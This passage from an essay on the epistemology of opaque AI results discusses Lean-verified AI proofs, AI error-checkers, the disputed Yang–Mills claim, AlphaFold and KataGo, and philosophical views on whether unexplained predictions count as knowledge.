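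The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is easier to check because it comes with a Lean proof. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the best known approximate solutions is hopelessly slow. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, quotes her first impressions in a blog post. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) adds that apparently no human had yet understood more than a few of the proofs. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked GPT-6 Astra what one central construction was supposed to achieve, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the text. She called the construction "some alien craziness" and still thinks there may be a more natural proof.

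Moshkovitz can have good reason to believe the theorem before she understands the proof, if someone has checked the formal statement. For the Hodge result, she or anyone else would have to follow the argument or trust a referee who had followed it.

### When another program referees the proof

For results without a Lean proof, mathematicians can ask other AI systems to look for mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one such system, OSVerify, checked eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem. It found a significant mistake in every one, although OpenAI had reviewed them internally. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the authors could repair the papers without giving up the main conclusions.

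This is close to the original idea behind debate. The experts had not found the mistakes themselves, but could recognise them once the program had pointed them out. It is much easier to check a claim that one particular step is wrong than a claim that every step is right.

The assurances were worth little. In an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 55 years, twelve rounds of checks by several leading models found nothing wrong with an early draft. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places. Another manuscript had a fatal error that three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had missed. Models trained on similar data may overlook the same things, so further rounds may add almost nothing. Twelve independent rounds would be strong evidence. If each caught the error half the time, all twelve would miss it only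 once in 4,096 cases.

OSVerify has the same problem. The cases show that it can find errors that other programs miss, but not how many it misses itself. A paper in which it finds no errors may still contain one that only a later program will catch.

### Agreeing on the statement

Even with a complete Lean proof, people have to read the theorem, which is easiest when it is short. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he released 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. The next day, independent mathematicians said that several proof checkers had accepted every step. Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them.

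Nobody can read a formal proof of 17 million lines, but a mathematician can check what it proves by comparing the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and the definition of the zeta function with their formal versions. The hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part ½.

The statement was harder to settle for OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a mathematical object and has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved existence, and a committee of five outside physicists examined the claim. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November they said they were satisfied, after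 checking that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the model had proved the wrong kind of existence. The official description of the problem excludes "weak-existence", which means showing that a sequence of approximations has a limit without showing that the limit has the required properties. Woit argues that this is all the Lean code proves, and that OpenAI's announcement was therefore misleading. He and the committee can agree that every line of the code is valid and still disagree about how much of the prize problem it solves. To settle that, physicists have to understand both the formal theorem and the official description, and compare them.

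## What the cases share, and whether unexplained results are knowledge

The physicists who approved OpenAI's Yang–Mills result did not claim to understand its written proof. Chess players, biologists and mathematicians accept many other results in a similar way, by comparing them with a standard that doesn't require anyone to know how the program reached them. These standards differ a good deal in which errors they can catch:

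| Result | Standard | Who can run the check | Error the check would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess endgame tables | A second computation by a separate program | Anyone with the skill and enough storage | A rule that both programmers misread in the same way |
| Go moves that professionals copied | Another program's evaluation, and the results of games | Any player with a free program | A misjudgement that the programs share |
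| Familiar concepts in chess networks | Probe scores on new positions, and changes to activations | Researchers who have the network | Concepts that nobody thought to define |
| AlphaZero's concepts, taught to grandmasters | AlphaZero's own moves in new puzzles | Researchers with access to AlphaZero | A gain that comes from general practice |
| KataGo's strength | Match results | Anyone with the free program | Mistakes in positions that ordinary opponents don't create |
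| AlphaFold's structures | Laboratory measurements | Laboratories able to measure the protein | Mistakes in proteins that nobody has measured |
| Features in protein language models | Labels in a database | Anyone with the model and the database | A feature that detects a protein family instead of the function in its label |
| AI-written proofs in Lean | A proof checker | Anyone with a computer | A formal theorem that differs from the intended one |

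The strength of a check has little to do with how well people understand the result. Endgame tables and Lean proofs have the strongest checks, yet no one can explain the 223-move win, and hardly anyone has read the longer proofs. The checks on AlphaZero's concepts and on the copied Go moves are weaker because they are partly circular.

Endgame tables and Lean proofs also cover every case, while most of the other checks cover only a sample. Philosophers disagree mainly about results outside the sample, such as the great majority of AlphaFold's 200 million predictions, which no laboratory has tested.

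### A choice among three claims

In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, the philosopher Zakharova argues that these predictions force a choice, because the following claims are each plausible but can't all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has tested is scientific knowledge only if it follows, in an appropriate way, from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
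3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of finding out what it is.

Suppose AlphaFold predicts the structure of a protein that no laboratory has measured. If the prediction is knowledge, the second claim requires a known principle behind it. Biologists have no general principle of folding from which to derive the structure, so the only candidate for that principle is whatever AlphaFold has learned, which nobody can read. Science would then know a principle that no human knows, which the third claim rules out.

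Rejecting any of the three claims has an unwelcome consequence. Someone who rejects the first has to say that biologists base much of their research on structures that science doesn't know. Someone who rejects the second has to accept that a guru who gave no reasons but had a good record of predicting Nobel-worthy discoveries would be producing scientific knowledge. Zakharova rejects the third and accepts that science can know things that nobody in it knows.

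#### Is a prediction like a lottery ticket?

Zakharova supports the second claim by comparing AlphaFold's predictions to lottery tickets. Someone who knows that only one ticket in a million wins still doesn't know that a particular ticket will lose. Similarly, someone who knows how often AlphaFold is right would not know from this that it is right about a particular protein.

A belief that a lottery ticket will lose rests only on the odds, so it would be the same if the ticket were about to win. AlphaFold's prediction depends on the particular protein, and the blind contests showed that it usually predicts a different fold for a protein with a different fold. The lottery comparison fits better when a prediction does not change with the facts. Co-folding models put ATP back into pockets that had probably lost the ability to hold it, so their prediction that ATP binds there is weak evidence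 that it does. Perhaps only some of a program's untested predictions, therefore, are good candidates for knowledge.

Zakharova considers a second, weaker claim, that enough data and good methods of filtering out falsehoods can substitute for a known theory. The objection is that this would show only that the predictions are reliable, which both sides already accept, and would not explain how they relate to an underlying principle. That is a fair complaint about a missing explanation, but it's less clear why it should count against knowledge. The weaker claim would also remove the conflict without requiring science to know a principle that nobody can state.

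#### Knowledge that belongs to nobody in particular

Zakharova defends rejecting the third claim by drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who treats scientific knowledge as something a community has. On this view, a reviewed textbook in a library contains knowledge even when nobody is thinking about its contents. Bird requires that a piece of knowledge can take the form of a proposition, that the community has ways of promoting its truth, and that it contributes to decisions or further research. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold's hidden principle can meet all three conditions, and that people's ability to read a textbook but not a network is incidental.

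The argument depends on the assumption that AlphaFold contains a principle of folding. Zakharova acknowledges this assumption, but the evidence on whether AlphaFold has learned an energy function is mixed, and AlphaFold's failures with proteins that have two folds count against it.

KataGo presents another difficulty, because whatever rule it had learned for judging groups of stones would have seemed to meet Bird's conditions before 2022, even though it was wrong about loops. People could state its verdicts as propositions and had tested them in matches and comparisons with other programs, and professionals acted on them. A false rule would not count as knowledge, yet nobody could tell which part of this one was false. Readers can find and correct a mistaken sentence in a textbook, so readability helps a community filter out falsehoods. A community can't check a hidden principle this way.

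### Trusting the people who ran the tests

Scientists constantly use results they can't follow, and a widespread view is that they do this by trusting colleagues who can. Inkeri Koskinen has argued that neural networks pose a particular problem for this kind of trust, because if nobody understands everything a network learned in training, there is no colleague to trust.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies that AlphaFold 2 is a counterexample. Relying on an opaque system requires the system to be reliable, but doesn't require anyone to understand it. Empirical tests must have convincingly established its reliability in the context in question, and the people who ran the tests must be trustworthy. This is the ordinary trust between researchers that a biologist already places in whoever calibrated the laboratory's microscope.

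The reply fits AlphaFold's contest results well, because the assessors were independent and the answers were not yet public. Ortmann's condition that the tests must suit the context is harder to apply. A KataGo user in 2021 would probably have described the context as games of Go against people and other programs. That description covers the games in which Kellin Pelrine, a human player making legal moves, later beat KataGo. KataGo was reliable in a narrower context, which nobody could have described without knowing that loops mattered.

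Koskinen's worry therefore still holds in part. A colleague who understands a method can often say where it will stop working. People who test a network can vouch for its results on the cases they tested, and perhaps on similar cases, but it may be unclear which cases are similar.

### When the model only suggests what to look for

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, thinks philosophers worry too much about opacity because they overlook how scientists use these models. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that an idea is correct. A network used only for discovery can be completely opaque, because scientists justify the resulting ideas by other means.

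His clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature, a number they compute by algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric quantities, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They then measured which inputs had the greatest effect on its errors, and three stood out. From these three they defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found knots that broke the first version of this conjecture and revised it. In the end they proved that for every knot K of a large class, called hyperbolic knots,

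|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³,

where σ is the signature, c is a constant, and vol and inj are two further geometric quantities. Nothing in the proof refers to the network. If the network had been faulty, the theorem would still be true.

Duede's other example is predicting where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. The best existing theory scored 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a network scored 0.85. When researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities, they found that three measures of stress accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists had not previously considered these measures relevant. Duede again argues that the improved theory has to be justified independently of the network, by fitting established physics and predicting aftershocks well.

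Several of the earlier cases fit this pattern. Pelrine got his plan from an opaque attacker, but his own wins showed that it worked. A chemist who finds candidate drugs with AlphaFold and then tests each one is also using the program for discovery. A Lean proof is the clearest case, because the program that writes it plays no part in checking it.

AlphaFold's structures often don't fit, because biologists use many of them as findings. Duede agrees, and in a footnote gives protein folding as an example where opacity hinders justification. So his distinction limits Zakharova's problem to fewer cases but doesn't solve it.

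Researchers can also easily move from one context to the other without noticing. A biologist may adopt a predicted structure as a hypothesis, design experiments around it for a year, and never test the structure itself. Even when everyone tests what the model suggests, the tests reveal only its false leads. If the network in the knot study had pointed to the wrong three quantities, the mathematicians might have found no theorem and concluded that there was nothing to find.

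### A good record with a hidden flaw

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a more general answer, called computational reliabilism. On this view, a belief based on the output of a reliable computer process is justified, even if nobody can follow the process step by step. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, explain how the view extends from computer simulations to learned systems.

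Reliability here means more than a high share of correct answers. Evidence for it can include checks that the program does what its designers intended, comparisons with known results, tests of whether small changes disrupt it, its record of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

KataGo would have done well on nearly all of these in 2021. It won its matches, people had used it successfully for two years, and professionals trusted it. Checking its results against a second program would have helped little, since Leela Zero turned out to have a similar weakness. If a player accepted KataGo's evaluation that an ordinary group was safe, the belief was justified according to reliabilism, which seems right.

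If the group formed a loop, the answer depends on what counts as the process. The belief was justified but false if the process is KataGo judging Go positions, which is reliable, and unjustified if the process is KataGo judging surrounded loops, which is unreliable. The definition includes no rule for choosing between these descriptions. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it also arises when reliabilism is applied to human perception and memory.

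The problem matters in practice because a good average can hide very poor performance in rare situations. If a dangerous loop arose in one ordinary game in 2,000, and KataGo lost nine in ten of those games, its overall score would fall by only 0.045 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

Buijsman and Durán acknowledge that the account doesn't specify the range of cases in which a model is reliable or how to combine the different kinds of evidence, and they leave both to the study of particular cases. In one of their examples, a network replaced part of a climate model, and its developers reported that it failed when the sea surface was more than 4 degrees warmer than in training. This limit is easy to state and to look out for because climate scientists already measure temperature. KataGo's users, by contrast, had no reason to keep a record of loops.

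The philosophers John Symons and Ramón Alvarado set a higher standard. They want trust in simulations to rest on established theory as well as on evidence and good engineering. This standard would have ruled out relying on KataGo's evaluations of loops, but also on its evaluations of ordinary groups and on most of AlphaFold's correct predictions.

Zakharova raises a different objection to reliabilism, that standard validation can't establish that AlphaFold is reliable about proteins whose structures nobody knows, since there is nothing to compare the predictions with. This is too strong as a general objection, because the contests test such proteins and the measurements arrive afterwards. It does apply to proteins that no laboratory can measure, especially if they differ from the measurable ones in ways that affect the prediction.

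Computational reliabilism seems to give the right answer about a case once the facts are known. It is less useful to someone who has only KataGo's record and wants to know whether the next position is one of the exceptions.

### How it learned, and what it learned

Finding the exceptions in advance would require knowing something about what the system has learned. The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes two ways a network can be opaque. People may not know how it learns, because training adjusts millions of numbers in ways nobody can follow. They may also not know what it has learned, meaning which patterns in the data its success depends on. Boge thinks ordinary computer simulations are opaque only in the first way, since people decide what goes into a simulation when they write it.

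Reducing one kind of opacity needn't reduce the other. A specialist could understand in detail how training changes KataGo's parameters and still not know that the trained network misjudges loops. Pelrine could see this error in a few game records without knowing how training had produced it.

Boge is most concerned about the second kind of opacity when a network searches data without human labels and finds something unexpected that people have no concepts to describe. The unlabelled features of protein language models come fairly close to this. A feature may mark a real pattern, but describing it in existing terms is likely to make it resemble something biologists already know.

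### Can an opaque model help anyone understand?

Emily Sullivan has argued that a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about limits understanding more than the model's opacity does. She calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty". If scientists have good evidence that a model tracks real relationships, it can help them understand the phenomenon even if they don't understand the model.

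Beisbart (2025) disagrees in part. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, he says that to understand why something is the case, a scientist must have an explanation that is at least roughly correct, accept it, have good reason to accept it, and be able to reason with it. He then considers someone who trains a network, obtains a prediction, and knows little else about how the network works.

Applied to AlphaFold, his reconstruction of such a prediction looks like this:

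- This protein has a certain sequence and certain relatives.
- Proteins have the structures that AlphaFold's function assigns to them.
- Therefore this protein has the predicted structure.

The argument may be sound, but its second premise includes no law, cause or mechanism. Nobody knows whether the network contains one. Low link uncertainty doesn't help, because even excellent evidence that AlphaFold's function is accurate doesn't explain why proteins fold as they do. By contrast, a conventional weather simulation may be too long for anyone to follow, but scientists know it contains the equations for the motion of air because they put them there.

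A network sometimes contains a known law. Beisbart discusses one trained on the orbits of the planets, from which researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But they had built two of Newton's other laws into it, so he calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

He agrees with Sullivan that networks can contribute to understanding when scientists run them many times and compare the results. In a study of global warming, for example, a learned model reproduced the observed rise in temperature only when its input included human influences on the climate. This suggests that those influences helped cause the warming, provided the researchers left out nothing important that changed along with them. The experiments with altered binding pockets used a similar method, but removing the supposed cause hardly changed the predictions.

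Much of the disagreement is therefore about what it means for a model to provide understanding. Sullivan counts models that help scientists make progress towards understanding, while Beisbart mainly asks whether anyone can learn from a prediction alone why it is true.

#### Knowing how to build one

Kieval and Westerblad, in *Deep Learning as Method-Learning*, describe a kind of understanding that doesn't involve explanation. Engineers learn which designs work for which problems. This knowledge gives them good reasons for their choices, even when they have no theory of the result.

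AlphaFold 2's designers, for example, chose a kind of network with no built-in preference for near neighbours, because distant parts of a protein chain can touch. They also knew that rotating a protein doesn't make it a different protein, so they designed the last part of the network so that rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. The network therefore doesn't have to learn every orientation separately.

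This is real understanding, and other engineers can use it to build new systems. But it is mainly about how to build networks, and it doesn't reliably predict where they will fail. David Wu knew KataGo's design better than anyone, but that did not prevent the flaw, and neither did a later switch to a transformer.

Kieval and Westerblad reply to Sullivan that some models may not help answer any explanatory questions, in which case practical understanding may be the best anyone can get. That seems right, but then people who use such a model have to find its limits by testing it.

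### What an explanation adds

The polynomial from the Lean example shows what they would gain from an explanation. A computer could evaluate x³ − x² − x + 1 at a thousand points between −1 and 10 and find no negative value. This is good evidence that the expression is never negative when x is −1 or more, but it leaves open whether the expression is negative at −2.

The expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, so the whole expression can be negative only if x + 1 is. This explanation shows that the claim fails below −1, where the expression is always negative. At −2, for example, it is −9. The explanation also makes mistakes easier to notice. If the computer had reported −4 at x = 3, anyone who knew the explanation would have suspected an error. The same reasoning also applies to new problems, such as showing without any tests that (x − 5)²(x + 3) is never negative when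 x is −3 or more.

Beisbart uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding, in which the ability to handle new cases is central. Hills holds that someone who understands why something happened can also work out what would have happened if the cause had been slightly different, and can explain a slightly different outcome. Pelrine's plan passes this test, since he could use it against programs that the attacker had never played. The explanation of the chess ending in which two kings race for a trapped rook also passes, since a player who understands it can predict how the result changes if one king starts a square closer.

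An explanation adds more when the check leaves more cases untested. An endgame table already gives the result of every position it covers, so an explanation can't make those results more certain, but it can help people who have to play without the table. AlphaFold makes predictions for many proteins whose structures haven't been measured, and an explanation of how it places a side chain could help biologists predict which proteins it will get wrong. According to specialists whom Buijsman and Durán cite, AlphaFold 2 works so well because the archive of measured structures already contains essentially every shape a single domain can take. If they are right, users have a reason to be more careful with structures that have few counterparts in the archive, such as unusual complexes.

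### Explanations that mislead

Explanations can also make people confident in things that are false. Beisbart cites the philosopher J. D. Trout's warning that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide, because people have had it about many explanations that explained very little.

In Go, for example, teachers who warned against the early 3-3 invasion could point to the wall it gives the opponent. The wall is real, but Go programs overturned the conclusion that the invasion was bad. Few players had much motive to test that conclusion because everyone knew the reason for it.

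An explanation can also give a good reason for a program's output but be wrong about how the program produced it. A biologist might say that a model places ATP in a pocket because positively charged amino acids attract it. The chemistry is sound, but the models' predictions for the altered pockets didn't depend on it. Someone who had accepted this explanation of the model would have trusted its predictions for those pockets.

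Like an explanation, a good record can mislead people, as KataGo's did, and it offers fewer places to look for a mistake. Some explanations are much easier to test than others. The false factorisation of the polynomial looks as convincing as the true one, but a single value of x is enough to refute it. The best available description of the concept behind AlphaZero's queen retreat could fit almost any position, so no single game could show it was wrong.
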